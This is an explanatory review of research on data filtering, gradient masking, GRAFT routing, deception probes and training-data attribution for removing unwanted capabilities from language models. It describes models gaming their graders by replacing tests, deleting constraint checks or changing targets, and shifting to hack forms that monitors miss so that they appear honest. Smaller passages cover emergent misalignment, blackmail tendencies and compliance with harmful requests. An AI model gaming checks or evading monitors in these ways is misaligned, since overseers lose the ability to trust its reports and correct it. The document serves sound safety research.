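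In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford tested tolerance to random labelling error by flipping labels from their best token classifier and training models with up to 521 million parameters on the resulting data. The classifier already disagreed with the SAE-based reference labels on 11% of tokens. Randomly flipping a share r of its labels raises the error rate to 0.11 + 0.78r, so flipping one label in ten raises it to about 19%.

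The compute slowdown fell roughly as a power law as the labelling error rate rose, so each doubling of the error rate, whether from 11% to 22% or from 22% to 44%, divided the slowdown by about the same factor. The first few percentage points of extra error therefore do the most harm, which gives a developer with a good classifier a strong reason to improve it further.

A developer who can't improve the classifier can lower its threshold to remove more text. Suppose that, in the same billion tokens, a moderate threshold removes 90% of the medical tokens and 5% of the others, leaving 20 million medical tokens and 760 million others. If an aggressive threshold removes 99.5% of the medical tokens and 40% of the others, it leaves 1 million and 480 million. Switching from the moderate threshold to the aggressive one therefore reduces the remaining medical text by a factor of 20 and the other text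 by just over a third.

Rathi and Radford found that aggressive filtering brought sufficiently large models closer to the best available combination of poor medical prediction and good general prediction. They explain that a large enough model can learn the wanted subjects from the remaining text. At any given size, though, more aggressive filters made models worse at everything, so developers need extra compute to make up for poor labels.

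This result doesn't show that a lower threshold can repair random errors. A lower threshold helps if the classifier gives the medical tokens it misses fairly high scores. Randomly flipped decisions are unrelated to the score, so lowering the threshold won't selectively correct them. Rathi and Radford also varied the threshold of their best classifier, not one of the artificially degraded ones. Aggressive filtering could plausibly make up for a bad classifier that is uncertain about difficult text, but their experiment doesn't test this directly.

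### Learning from weak labels

Errors in the labels used to build a filter may not all carry over to its final decisions, because a classifier learns one rule from many labels and can average out some of the mistakes. To test this, Rathi and Radford trained weak classifiers on top of a language model with 13 million parameters and used them to label new text. They then trained a stronger classifier, built on a model with 224 million parameters, on those labels.

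The strong classifier, trained on the weak one's labels, became more accurate than the weak one on individual tokens but was consistently less accurate on whole documents. One possible reason is that the full training set had about 64 token labels for each document label. A classifier that sees the word "catheter" in hundreds of places can learn that it is medical even if some of the labels are wrong. A document classifier has fewer examples to help it correct for a wrong label, and a strong one may have enough capacity to reproduce the weak classifier's errors.

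The weak labels came from a real classifier, so their errors were not purely random. This makes the token result more useful in practice, because a developer who starts with weak labels will have similar errors. But the improvement applies only to the classifier, and the model still trains on every medical token that the filter misses.

### How much gets through gradient masking

Shilov and colleagues measured how much the parameters the developer keeps after Selective Gradient Masking learn from unlabelled examples. They used the bilingual stories, with Spanish as the language to remove. They first trained ordinary models on all the English text plus increasing amounts of Spanish, which gave them a curve relating the number of Spanish tokens in training to the model's loss on Spanish.

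They then trained a model with masking, left some of the Spanish unlabelled, deleted the reserved parameters and measured the loss. From the curve, they read off how many Spanish tokens would have given an ordinary model the same loss. They define leakage as

leakage = (Spanish tokens that would give an ordinary model the same loss) / (unlabelled Spanish tokens in the masked run).

For example, when 20% of the Spanish was left unlabelled, the model saw 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After deletion, it was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so the leakage was 0.965/144, or about 0.007. A filter has a leakage of 1 by definition, since the model learns normally from whatever the filter misses.

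In the largest model, with 64 million parameters, leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 with up to 40% of the Spanish text unlabelled. Leakage was higher in smaller models, the smallest of which had 8 million parameters. Masking did better than filtering as soon as any labels were missing. With filtering, the model's loss on Spanish dropped quickly when even a small share of the Spanish text got through, while masking was much less sensitive to unlabelled text.

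The leakage figures may be somewhat too low. Deleting parameters can make a model assign extremely low probabilities to some tokens, which raises its loss even if it retains the knowledge. Shilov and colleagues usually correct for this by adjusting the model's overall preference for each token, but they skipped the correction when measuring leakage to make models of different sizes easier to compare. The problem would affect only the masked models, because the ordinary models on the curve had no deleted parameters.

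### False positives under masking

A classifier can miss examples it should catch, and it can also flag harmless text. Shilov and colleagues varied both kinds of error in the bilingual experiment, from a classifier that catches everything to one that catches almost nothing, and compared masking with filtering at each combination.

Masking removed more Spanish than filtering did, unless the classifier caught every Spanish story, in which case filtering could match it. The difference was greatest when the classifier caught between 40% and 80% of the Spanish stories.

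In most combinations, masking made the model worse at English than filtering did. The gap was largest with a nearly perfect classifier and shrank as the classifier got worse. False positives hurt both methods, because filtering discards a wrongly flagged English story and masking confines it to parameters that the developer deletes. Masking's advantage is in handling harmful text that the classifier misses, so a developer with an excellent classifier has little reason to accept the greater loss in English ability.

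### Natural label noise in Wikipedia

The Wikipedia experiment tests masking with naturally occurring label errors. Shilov and colleagues labelled each article with the one topic that Wikipedia's classifier scored highest, so an article on a disease might be labelled medicine even if it explains a good deal of biology. The filter that removes only biology articles keeps all of that text. The stricter filter removes it, but only by discarding all articles on medicine and the other related subjects.

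That would explain why masking, averaged over three runs, removed more biology than either filter but kept more of the related subjects than the stricter filter. The researchers conclude that the model trained with masking kept some of the medicine in such articles while learning less of their biology.

The higher biology loss came from a moderate rise across many tokens, not from a few extremely badly predicted ones, which suggests a general loss of knowledge. Removing articles on the military and warfare instead, with history, biography and transport as the related subjects, produced a similar pattern.

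The experiment is limited as evidence about random error in two ways. The missed biology was concentrated in particular subjects, so the errors were not random, and nobody knows how much biology the labels missed. The filters also worked well despite the noise, and the stricter one reduced biology performance to the level expected from only 4% of the original training compute. Shilov and colleagues acknowledge that figures like this could make filtering look practical, but they argue that larger models might learn more from the few documents a filter misses.

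### Routing with few labels

Ward and colleagues tested how few labels GRAFT needs in reinforcement learning. They used a 135-million-parameter model in six small environments, with three runs per setting. In each environment, the monitor could recognise only some kinds of hack. They made it flag each recognisable hack with a probability of 1, 0.5, 0.25 or 0.1, and compared GRAFT with a penalty of 2 points.

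GRAFT led to less hacking than the penalty at every level. Even when the monitor flagged only one recognisable hack in ten, GRAFT often reduced hacking substantially. But it often did worse on the intended task.

Much of the hacking that remained under the penalty may have come from kinds that the monitor never flags, rather than from its random misses. In one environment, the model earned 0.1 points for adding a word such as "actually" to its answer. A 2-point penalty that applies one time in ten subtracts 0.2 points on average, which is more than the reward for one such word.

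GRAFT's success with so few labels is harder to explain. If the monitor flags a share p of the hacks, the retain adapter gets 1 − p updates per hack and the forget adapter gets 1 + p, because flagged hacks have double weight. At a recall of 0.1, the retain adapter gets 0.9 updates per hack and the forget adapter gets 1.1. If only the number of updates mattered, the retain adapter should learn to hack almost as well as the forget adapter.

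Absorption, or another mechanism that Ward and colleagues propose, could explain the difference. The anchor updates may also have contributed, since they used a fifth of the answers in each step and included a penalty for flagged hacks. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of routing.

### The Terminal Wrench experiment

A larger test used Terminal Wrench, a collection of attempts by advanced language models at multi-step programming tasks whose grading can be exploited. Ward and colleagues built a training set in which half of the attempts involved cheating, according to a language-model judge. They labelled a random 20% of the attempts that involved cheating and left all the others unlabelled. Then they trained Qwen3-32B to imitate the attempts and tested it on 99 new tasks.

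These labels were of little use for filtering. Removing the labelled attempts, which made up a tenth of the data, only reduced the share of cheating attempts from 50% to 44%.

When the test prompt told the model to look for ways to subvert the task, the model trained with GRAFT cheated on none of the 99 tasks. The original Qwen3-32B and a model trained on perfectly filtered data each cheated on about 30%. The GRAFT model also solved about as many tasks honestly as the model trained on filtered data. When the researchers trained both adapters on all the data and then deleted one, the model cheated on about 80% of the tasks, so the labels made a large difference.

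The results were less clear when the model was not asked to cheat. Every method except simple filtering and ordinary training kept cheating below about 5% of tasks. One of these methods used two adapters without routing, and it also solved more tasks honestly than GRAFT did, so the experiment gives little reason to prefer routing in this setting.

Each method had only one training run. A model that cheats on 3% of tasks would still have about a 5% chance of cheating on none out of 99, so a score of zero doesn't rule out occasional cheating. A model that refuses to cheat when the user explicitly asks it to is also ignoring an instruction, which Ward and colleagues say may be undesirable. They add that realistic labelling errors depend on context, whereas the errors in this experiment were selected at random.

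### Whether larger models make imperfect filters safer

Rathi and Radford concluded that filtering becomes more effective with scale, because the compute slowdown grew with model size. But Shilov and colleagues argue that larger models need more accurate filters. They cite data-poisoning research by Souly and colleagues, who found that the number of documents an attacker must plant in the training data to influence a model stayed roughly constant as models grew.

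The keyword list from *Deep Ignorance* illustrates the second argument. In the earlier example, it missed about 720 hazardous documents in a corpus of a million, so it would miss about 7,200 in a corpus of ten million. If 1,000 documents were enough to teach a dangerous skill to a model of any size, the filter would be good enough for the smaller corpus but not for the larger one, where its recall would have to rise from 98% to about 99.7%.

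These positions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different quantities. The slowdown is measured relative to an unfiltered model, so it can grow while filtered models keep getting better at the subject. Rathi and Radford's largest model used roughly 900 times as much compute as their smallest. With document filtering, the slowdown was about 30-fold, so the largest filtered model predicted medical text as well as an unfiltered model trained with 30 times the compute of the smallest. With token removal, the slowdown was over 7,000-fold, which more than offset the increase in model size over that range and left the largest filtered model worse at medicine than the smallest unfiltered one.

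The poisoning result may not carry over to filtering. An attacker writes the planted documents to teach one behaviour, while the documents a filter misses are ordinary texts covering different parts of a subject. Learning to do something dangerous may require many separate facts, and a random sample might not include them all.

Rathi and Radford defend aggressive filtering by arguing that large models can learn a subject from the little text that remains. The same ability would help a model learn from the hazardous text that a filter misses. They recognise this danger, and suggest that the benefit of filtering might grow with model size at first, but that this trend might reverse once models can pick up a skill from a few examples. They recommend testing models with more than 7 billion parameters.

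Shilov and colleagues hope masking will avoid the problem because leakage fell as their models grew. But their largest model had only 64 million parameters, and Roland and colleagues found that larger models were still better at a removed subject in absolute terms. The noisy-label experiments on filtering used models with at most 521 million parameters, so neither group has varied the amount of label error in models large enough to have dangerous abilities.

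## What happens to misbehaviour that the labels miss

If a monitor's errors are random, it catches every kind of cheating some of the time, so all cheating loses some reward on average. But real monitors tend to miss the same kinds every time, and the model can learn to cheat in the ways this coverage gap leaves unpenalised.

A monitor can catch 90% of all cheating and still miss one kind entirely. The earlier result, that a penalty P lowers the expected reward for cheating relative to honesty by P(t − f), assumes that the monitor's recall, t, is the same for every kind. For the missed kind, t is 0. False alarms still lower the expected reward for honesty, so the penalty gives this kind a relative advantage of Pf, which grows with P.

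Suppressing visible misbehaviour can also favour hidden misbehaviour, because training compares answers to the same prompt. Suppose a model can't solve a problem honestly and gives five answers: three visible cheats, one hidden cheat and one wrong answer. Each cheat earns 1 point and the wrong answer earns 0, so the average is 0.8 and the hidden cheat is only 0.2 above it. If each visible cheat loses 2 points, the average falls to −0.4 and the hidden cheat is 1.4 above it. The update now favours the hidden cheat much more strongly, even though its reward hasn't changed.

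Cloud and colleagues distinguished this problem from a shortage of labels in a grid experiment where the agent could tell which squares were under observation. The agent never learned the task when they trained it only on episodes with an observed ending, however long training lasted, but it eventually did when they used a similarly reduced random sample of all episodes, with every ending known.

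### A monitor that sees one hack in three

Ward and colleagues tested a coverage gap most fully in the numbers game they used for GRAFT, which is called Countdown-Code. Suppose the numbers are 3, 4 and 6 and the target is 42. An honest answer is (3 + 4) × 6. Since the model also returns the test that checks its answer, it can cheat in three ways:

- Test replacement: it swaps the test for one that accepts anything.
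- Constraint removal: it deletes the check that each number appears exactly once, then answers 6 × 6 + 6.
- Problem substitution: it changes the target to 13 and answers 3 + 4 + 6.

The monitor flagged every test replacement and nothing else. Before reinforcement learning, Qwen3-8B cheated on 4.7% of problems, including 2.0% where it replaced the tests, so the monitor would have caught about two in five cheats. The researchers then trained the model for 200 steps, with three runs for each comparison method and eight for GRAFT.

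Without intervention, the model learned to replace the test on most problems. Two of the three runs collapsed, and the model became much worse at solving problems honestly than at the start.

With a penalty on flagged answers, the model completely stopped replacing the test and instead removed the constraint check on about 26% of problems. Several penalty sizes gave similar results. By the end, the monitor caught none of the cheating, so a developer who relied on it might have concluded that the model was honest. Ward and colleagues illustrate this with a plausible rule for choosing which model to release, which scores each model by its reward minus twice its rate of flagged cheating. Excluding GRAFT, this rule picks a penalised model that cheats on 28% of problems.

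With GRAFT, the model replaced the test on up to 38% of problems while both adapters were on. After the researchers deleted the forget adapter, the model cheated in any way on only 1.6% of problems, below the starting rate. The researchers report that on a version of the game with no test to edit, it solved about 16 percentage points more problems than the starting model, though their detailed solve rates imply 19 points. This matched the best of the other methods.

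Routing was necessary for this result. When the researchers trained the same two adapters on every answer and deleted one afterwards, the model solved problems equally well but still cheated on about 22% of them. Training only on the anchor problems, which were ordinary programming exercises, didn't teach the model to cheat, but it barely improved the model's performance.

### Methods that don't use the monitor during training

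Inoculation prompting and preventative steering don't penalise flagged answers, so they don't favour hidden hacks over flagged ones. Ward and colleagues tested both methods in Countdown-Code. For inoculation, they tried several instructions, such as telling the model to rewrite the test so that it always passes, and reported results for the best one. For steering, they built the vector from the starting model's cheating and honest answers.

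Both methods reduced cheating without eliminating it, and both left the model worse at the game than GRAFT did. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to inoculation prompting. The researchers tuned the learning rate separately for GRAFT, steering and the penalty, but for inoculation they reused the rate from the runs without intervention, most of which had collapsed.

Inoculation prompting did much better in a second version of the game, where cheating was rewarded on only half of the problems. The prompts for the other half included a notice that the grader would ignore any changes to the test. All the methods then solved problems about equally well, and inoculation prompting matched GRAFT on cheating too. GRAFT's lead over it may therefore depend on the model being able to cheat on every problem and having little reason to practise honest solutions.

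The cheating also carried over to other tasks. On the new programming problems, GRAFT kept cheating close to the original model's rate of about 10%. The rates for the other methods, summed over the kinds of cheating that Ward and colleagues list, were about 39% for the penalised models, 43% for preventative steering and 25% for inoculation prompting. GRAFT had an advantage because its anchor problems came from the same collection, in a form that didn't allow cheating. But the version without routing used the same anchor problems and still cheated about 25% of the time.

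### "Actually" and "indeed"

The six small environments for the 135-million-parameter model show the same effect in a simpler form. In one of them, the model answers questions about everyday objects. A correct answer earns 1 point. If the question is about colour, the model also earns 0.1 points for each different filler word it uses from a list of four: "actually", "exactly", "quite" and "indeed". The monitor flags the first three but never "indeed". With the 10-point penalty that the researchers chose for this environment, the rewards are:

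| Answer to "What color is a banana?" | Without a penalty | With a penalty |
|---|---|---|
| A banana is yellow. | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| A banana is actually yellow. | 1.1 | −8.9 |
| A banana is indeed yellow. | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Without a penalty, the trained model often used both "actually" and "indeed". With the penalty, it settled on "indeed", which was then the highest-scoring answer. Screening has the same flaw. It drops the "actually" answers from the update, but among the remaining answers, "indeed" still scores 0.1 higher than the plain answer.

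In the other environments, the model could earn extra reward by repeating a phrase, copying a list instead of sorting it, or adding filler words or flattery. Each monitor recognised only some forms of the hack. Across all six environments, with three runs per method, both the penalty and screening nearly eliminated the forms the monitor recognised, but the models used the other forms at high rates. GRAFT left less hacking than any other method and still improved the model at its intended task, though often by less than the penalty did. Before the researchers deleted the forget adapter, the GRAFT models hacked and did not avoid the forms that the monitor flagged.

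These results show that a penalty can push a model into a coverage gap, but not how often this happens in practice. Ward and colleagues adjusted the environments until penalties failed to suppress the undetected hacks, but they say they did not adjust the environments to make GRAFT succeed.

GRAFT's anchor updates in these environments included a penalty, so the researchers also ran a version without one, using prompts where hacking was impossible as the anchor. GRAFT still removed all the hacking, even with 16 ordinary answers for every anchor answer. A penalty did not eliminate hacking in five of the six environments, even when half of the answers came from those prompts. But practice on those prompts may explain much of the improvement at the intended task.

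### When routing fails

GRAFT depends on carry-over from detected hacks to undetected ones, which didn't always happen, even between words as similar as "actually" and "indeed". In an environment based on adding three-digit numbers, the monitor originally flagged only "indeed". When Ward and colleagues made it flag the other three words but not "indeed", the model trained with GRAFT hacked about 60% of the time.

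Two other environments passed the same kind of reversal. The researchers think this is because the monitor still caught a substantial share of the hacks. The starting model's habits fit this explanation in the addition task, where about 80% of its hacks contained "indeed". But GRAFT worked in the task about objects, even though about 80% of the starting model's hacks there used only "indeed", which the monitor also missed. So a developer can't predict the outcome just from the share of hacks the monitor misses at the start, and usually wouldn't know that share.

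Countdown-Code provides little evidence about carry-over, because under GRAFT the model used only one hack, replacing the test. If a developer fixed the environment so that replacing the test no longer earned reward, the model might turn to the other two hacks, and the forget adapter would have no flagged examples to learn from. Fixing a known loophole, though normally good practice, could therefore remove part of GRAFT's protection against unknown ones.

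### Gaps in data filters

Data filters can have gaps that are even harder to notice, because harmful training data may not look harmful. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes datasets of false facts that make a model broadly misaligned after fine-tuning. Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, flagged at most 2.2% of any dataset, and GPT-4o flagged at most 1.2% when asked to judge harm. The same false fact did less damage when the training text described a world in which it was true, although the two kinds of text did not visibly differ in harmful content. A classifier that looks for harmful content therefore has little to detect. Methods that trace a behaviour back to the responsible training examples can't help before training either, because the behaviour doesn't exist yet.

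*Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

Engels and Nanda (2026) report in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* that filtering fine-tuning data often does surprisingly little to remove an unwanted trait. The traits they studied included confusion about the date and a tendency to blackmail in a contrived test. Both came largely from the "teacher" model that had written the training answers. For each trait, replacing the teacher's answers to a small set of prompts with another model's answers removed the trait, but deleting those prompts did not.

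One possible explanation is that many of the remaining examples show the trait too mildly for a filter to detect. Another is that a teacher can pass on traits through data that seem unrelated to them. Engels and Nanda still don't know which examples or features of the data are responsible. If the second explanation is right, better labels for visible misbehaviour won't close the gap, because the examples that pass on the trait don't show any misbehaviour.

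### Whether a contrast set covers more than its examples

Supporters of label-free targeting hope to avoid coverage gaps by targeting a general concept, such as dishonesty, instead of a list of known hacks. Wu and Tang (2026) provide the best evidence for this approach in *From Rebound to Remedy*. For each of three concepts, they wrote 80 pairs of sentences and used 60 to find an activation direction. None of the pairs involved programming. One sentence about shortcuts described closing customer complaints without fixing them because the metric rewarded closures.

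They then trained models on programming problems where the model could overwrite the tests. The shortcut direction separated hacks from other answers with an AUC of 0.97. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen hack scores higher than a randomly chosen non-hack, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Directions for wordiness, formality and code style had AUCs between 0.51 and 0.57.

When Wu and Tang reduced the reward for answers with high shortcut scores, hacking fell from 99.9% to 24.9% in Phi-4-mini, which has about 4 billion parameters, and from 75.2% to 16.0% in Qwen3-8B. In Phi-4-mini, hacking fell slightly less, to 31.6%, when the penalty came from a language-model judge asked to look for any exploitation of the grader.

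A contrast set can therefore pick out a hack that its examples never mention. But the directions for the other two concepts, deception and awareness of being evaluated, tracked the hacking much less closely. All three directions had sorted the 20 held-out pairs perfectly, so the contrast sets alone didn't show which concept would work. Wu and Tang found out by comparing the directions with hacks they could already identify. A developer facing an unknown hack couldn't make that comparison and would have to guess, and might reasonably choose deception. The experiment also included only one kind of hack, so it doesn't show whether the shortcut direction would detect others.

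Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, tested how well a contrast set for deception generalises. They gave Gemma 2 9B the same factual statements after an honest instruction and after a deceptive one, then trained probes to tell the two sets of activations apart. The usual instructions are to pretend to be an honest or a deceptive person. A probe trained with these was nearly perfect on a test where the model was instructed to lie, with an AUC of 0.984. Its AUC was 0.374 on a test where the model lied under pressure about facts it knew. An AUC below 0.5 means that the probe usually gave honest answers higher deception scores than lies.

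The researchers then wrote pairs for 16 specific kinds of deception, including bluffing, concealment and lying under pressure. The pair about pressure raised the AUC on the difficult test to 0.697. Across 2,000 probes, the choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, far more than the layer or the training facts. The share was almost the same (71.0%) with Llama 3.3 70B.

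Matching the pair to the kind of deception helps only if the developer knows what kind to expect. The best single probe, chosen using separate validation data, raised the average AUC over ten tests from 0.689 to 0.721. Choosing the best specialised probe for each test raised it to 0.797, but that choice relied on the test results. Experiments with synthetic data suggest that a developer who knew the type of deception could make a similar choice in advance.

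The model's activations seem to contain the information needed to detect these lies. When Natarajan and colleagues trained a probe on labelled examples from the same dataset as the test, its AUC was at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. Some of that accuracy may come from quirks of each dataset, but the gap between these probes and those trained on a general contrast set is large. This suggests that a general contrast set often picks out a different feature from the one that identifies a particular kind of lie.

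### Whether unsupervised discovery finds what nobody named

Unsupervised discovery doesn't require anyone to think of the misbehaviour in advance. One method, Contrast-Consistent Search, gives a model the same claim twice, followed once by "yes" and once by "no". It then looks for a direction in the model's activations that gives the two versions confident and opposite scores. This direction is meant to represent truth, but other features can fit the same pattern.

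In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested this and related methods on Llama 3.1 8B and 70B. They found that the methods tend to pick out whatever feature is most prominent in the model's activations. When they asked the 8B model whether political statements were true, nearly every method sorted the statements more by political leaning than by truth. In a set of mathematics problems, they added a character who agreed with one of the two proposed solutions, chosen at random. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points.

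Rare misbehaviour is also hard to detect, because a method can't find a difference that hardly appears in its data. Canavan and colleagues tested whether the methods could distinguish malicious computer commands from safe ones after training on data that was 99% or 100% safe. Only one method had an AUC above 0.75, and it used a supervised probe trained on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger. Its AUC was 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter model but 0.67 with the smaller one.

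An unbalanced training set doesn't always cause failure. On the mathematics problems, some unsupervised methods worked at least as well when every training solution was wrong as when half were. But they did much worse when every solution was right, which is closer to what a developer looking for rare misbehaviour would have. Reward hacking was far rarer than 1% when Wong and colleagues began training, so misbehaviour was much more common even in the set with 1% malicious commands.

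Canavan and colleagues also warn that such failures can go unnoticed, because people use unsupervised methods mainly where they have no correct labels to check the results against. A labelled sample of the misbehaviour would reveal the failure, but a developer who had one would have less need for an unsupervised method.

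## Choosing which training data to remove: judges, probes and activation scores compared

A developer who lacks correct labels can test a proposed target by removing the data it picks out, retraining the model and measuring its behaviour. This takes a lot of compute in pretraining but is practical in post-training, the later stages in which a model learns to act as an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning the model imitates example answers, and in preference training it learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. According to Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties*, most safety-relevant properties of the Gemini models seem to come from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning. The researchers don't claim that this holds for other models.

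Training data attribution is the search for the training examples responsible for a model's behaviour. Researchers score every example, remove the highest-scoring ones, retrain the model and measure the behaviour again. The scores can come from a judge's labels or from the model's internals, so researchers can compare the two approaches directly.

### Four ways to score an example

A language-model judge reads each example and scores it against a written description of the behaviour. This is per-example labelling by software.

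A probe learns to detect the behaviour from a separate contrast set. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (2026), Rosser and Lee had a 32-billion-parameter model write answers that strongly showed a behaviour and answers that strongly avoided it. They trained a probe to tell the two kinds apart, then applied it to the average activations of each training example.

*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a third method, which compares differences in activations. For a test prompt, Xiao and Aranguri subtract the activations for the answer the model gave before preference training from those for the answer it gave afterwards. For a training pair, they subtract the activations for the rejected answer from those for the preferred one. They compute the cosine similarity of the two differences, which ranges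 from −1 (opposite directions) to 1 (the same direction).

Suppose the behaviour's difference is (3, 4) and a training pair's is (4, 3). The similarity is (3 × 4 + 4 × 3)/(5 × 5) = 0.96, so the pair probably encourages the behaviour. Swapping the pair's two answers gives −0.96. A pair with a difference of (4, −3) scores 0 and probably has little effect.

The fourth method uses gradients. If training on an example changes the parameters in much the same direction as training on the bad behaviour, the example probably contributes to that behaviour. Pan, Shi and colleagues (2025, *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution*) used this method in one test to find 97 unsafe examples they had added to about 42,000 ordinary ones. They found that long harmful answers made poor targets, because most of their words are harmless and weaken the signal.

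To solve this, the researchers added some labels. A safety classifier picked out fewer than 200 suspicious training examples, people checked them, and the confirmed ones became the target for the gradient method. This improved detection by up to 7.5% over existing detectors, on a measure that combines precision and recall. For gender bias, where the answers were short, the method needed no labelled examples and improved detection by up to 44.1%.

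### How projection scores approximate influence

The standard gradient method is the influence function, which estimates how a behaviour would change if one training example counted slightly more. For a training example z with loss L(z), and any smooth measure φ of the behaviour, the influence is

−∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

Here ∇ is the gradient with respect to the model's parameters, and H is a matrix describing how the training loss curves around the trained model. The product −H⁻¹∇L(z) estimates how the parameters would move, and ∇φ converts that movement into a change in behaviour.

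Researchers usually take φ to be the loss on one test answer, which favours training examples that merely share its vocabulary. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an answer about violent revenge that also mentioned identity checks and speech laws. Ordinary influence functions linked it to groups of training examples about legal terms and tax relief. Kowal and colleagues instead set φ to v·a(x), the projection of the model's activations on a test input x onto a concept direction v. This linked the answer to examples about criminality, conspiracy theories and historical oppression.

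Both versions are slow because they need gradients for every example and an approximation of H. Kowal and colleagues show how to reach a much simpler score in five steps:

1. Write both gradients in terms of activations at one layer. If J_x and J_z describe how the activations on x and z change with the parameters, then ∇φ = J_xᵀv and ∇L(z) = J_zᵀg, where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations on z.
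2. Ignore the curvature by replacing H with the identity matrix. The influence becomes −vᵀJ_xJ_zᵀg.
3. Replace J_xJ_zᵀ with the identity matrix too, which leaves −v·g.
4. The vector −g points towards activations that would make the training answer more likely. Approximate it by a(z) − a(z′), where z′ is the same prompt with the model's own answer. The score is now v·[a(z) − a(z′)].
5. Drop the model's own answer, which leaves v·a(z).

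The fourth step gives the projection difference, which Runjin Chen and colleagues used in *Persona Vectors* to find fine-tuning data that would give a model an unwanted trait. The last step gives the Vector Filter, as Kowal and colleagues call it, which is the same projection used earlier to score the reckless and careful answers.

Leaving out the model's own answer can change the ranking. Suppose one training answer scores 7 for recklessness and the model's own answer to the same prompt scores 6.5. In a second example, the training answer scores 5 and the model's own answer scores 2. The Vector Filter ranks the first example higher, although the model has little to learn from it. Ranking by projection difference puts the second example first, because its difference is 3 and the other's is 0.5.

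The third step, which replaces the matrix J_xJ_zᵀ with the identity, may matter more. This matrix describes how training on one input changes the activations on another. Replacing it assumes, for example, that what the model learns from a maths problem carries over fully to a question about revenge. Kowal and colleagues take this step to save computation and call the result a first-order approximation, but the derivation doesn't guarantee that it is close.

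### Speed and accuracy

Scoring 1,000 examples took 1,170 seconds with Concept Influence, 142 with the projection difference and 57 with the Vector Filter. The Vector Filter was therefore over 20 times faster than Concept Influence. The projection difference was only about 8 times faster because it requires the model to first write its own answer to every prompt. In their summary, Kowal and colleagues describe both approximations as over 20 times faster, which their timings don't support for the projection difference.

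The accuracy comparison used Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, each fine-tuned on four datasets in which half the examples were bad. The bad examples were extreme opinions, dangerous medical advice, insecure code or wrong solutions to maths problems, depending on the dataset. A language model then rated how "evil" each fine-tuned model's answers were, from 0 to 100. With Qwen2.5-7B, removing the highest-scoring training examples lowered this rating for every dataset, and Concept Influence worked better than ordinary influence functions.

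The fast methods did well on opinions and medical advice, which resemble the test questions. On the maths data, the Vector Filter sometimes completely failed to identify the harmful examples. The projection difference also became less reliable when the training data were unlike the test questions.

Examples with the same label can also have very different effects, so labeling code as secure or insecure doesn't identify the most harmful insecure examples. When the researchers trained only on the insecure-code examples with the highest influence scores, the evil rating was about 10, compared with about 1 for the full dataset.

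Kowal and colleagues also tested the methods on OASST1, a public collection of human-written conversations, about 2–3% of it toxic. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on the English part raised its score on an instruction-following test from 38 to 67, but raised its evil rating from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% that the Vector Filter ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score with an evil rating of 0.8.

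This is a good result for the method that needs the least compute, although the ratings were low throughout. Some of the improvement may come from training on less data, which leaves a model closer to its starting point. The evil rating generally rose with the amount of data, whichever method ranked it.

### A harmful behaviour in OLMo 2

Xiao and Aranguri studied a behaviour that nobody had planted in OLMo 2 7B, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after preference training. Both versions refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor. When the request ended with "(no more than 50 words)", the earlier version still refused every time, but the later one complied 95% of the time. Formatting instructions had a similar effect on other harmful requests, and the problem was worse in the 32-billion-parameter model.

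The researchers collected 150 prompts that produced this change and averaged the differences in activations into one vector, which they call a probe. Adding the vector to the earlier model made it comply with harmful requests, but only when the requests included a formatting instruction, so the vector captured something fairly specific to this behaviour.

The researchers ranked all 378,000 preference pairs by similarity to the vector, removed the top 30,000 and repeated the preference training. Harmful answers to 120 requests taken from real conversations fell by 63%. With 30,000 pairs removed, the vector worked better than both a gradient method and a judge that compared the toxicity of the two answers in each pair. When they removed far fewer pairs, both alternatives worked better than the vector.

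Swapping the preferred and rejected answers in the same 30,000 pairs reduced the behaviour by 78%, with a small drop in maths performance. Unlike removal, swapping trains the model towards the opposite preference. GPT-4o had chosen the preferred answers by grading them against a rubric. In the top-ranked pairs, the preferred answer complied with a harmful or explicit request and the rejected answer was a refusal, so the researchers suspect systematic labelling errors.

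Whether these are errors depends on what the developer wants the model to refuse. The prompt in one of the top five pairs requested a poem mocking a public figure's appearance. In a pair at the bottom of the ranking, the preferred response was a refusal to write a sarcastic review of a children's television show. Filtering and swapping both slightly increased refusals of harmless requests.

The largest reduction, 84%, came from a cruder method, which removed every pair containing an answer from any of the four language models that seemed most responsible. Twenty models had written the answers. If they had contributed equally, this would remove about 37% of the data, compared with 8% for the filter. The ranking methods each produced a different set of four, so it's unclear how responsible those particular models were.

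### What the ranking cost

Ranking the full dataset cost about $30 with the vector, $320 with the gradient method and $500 with the judge. These figures exclude the cost of building the vector. To find the 150 prompts, Xiao and Aranguri started with 8,000 and generated 100 answers to each, with and without formatting instructions, from both versions of the model. A judge then scored every answer.

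That comes to 3.2 million answers, while the training data contained only about 756,000. The gradient method also used the 150 prompts, but the judge that ranked the training data didn't need them. The vector therefore saves money only if a developer can find suitable prompts more cheaply or reuse the vector on other datasets.

### Finding a behaviour without naming it

Xiao and Aranguri wanted to trace a behaviour they had noticed in real conversations. They also tried to find behaviours without specifying any in advance. They took random test prompts and random training pairs, computed the similarity between every prompt and every pair, and used a standard clustering method to group those with similar patterns.

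Two of the clusters contained harmful requests that the model had refused before preference training and obeyed afterwards. The matching training pairs favoured compliance for one cluster but refusal for the other, so on the second cluster the model had learned the opposite of the behaviour its pairs favoured. Other clusters reflected changes in formatting and longer greetings.

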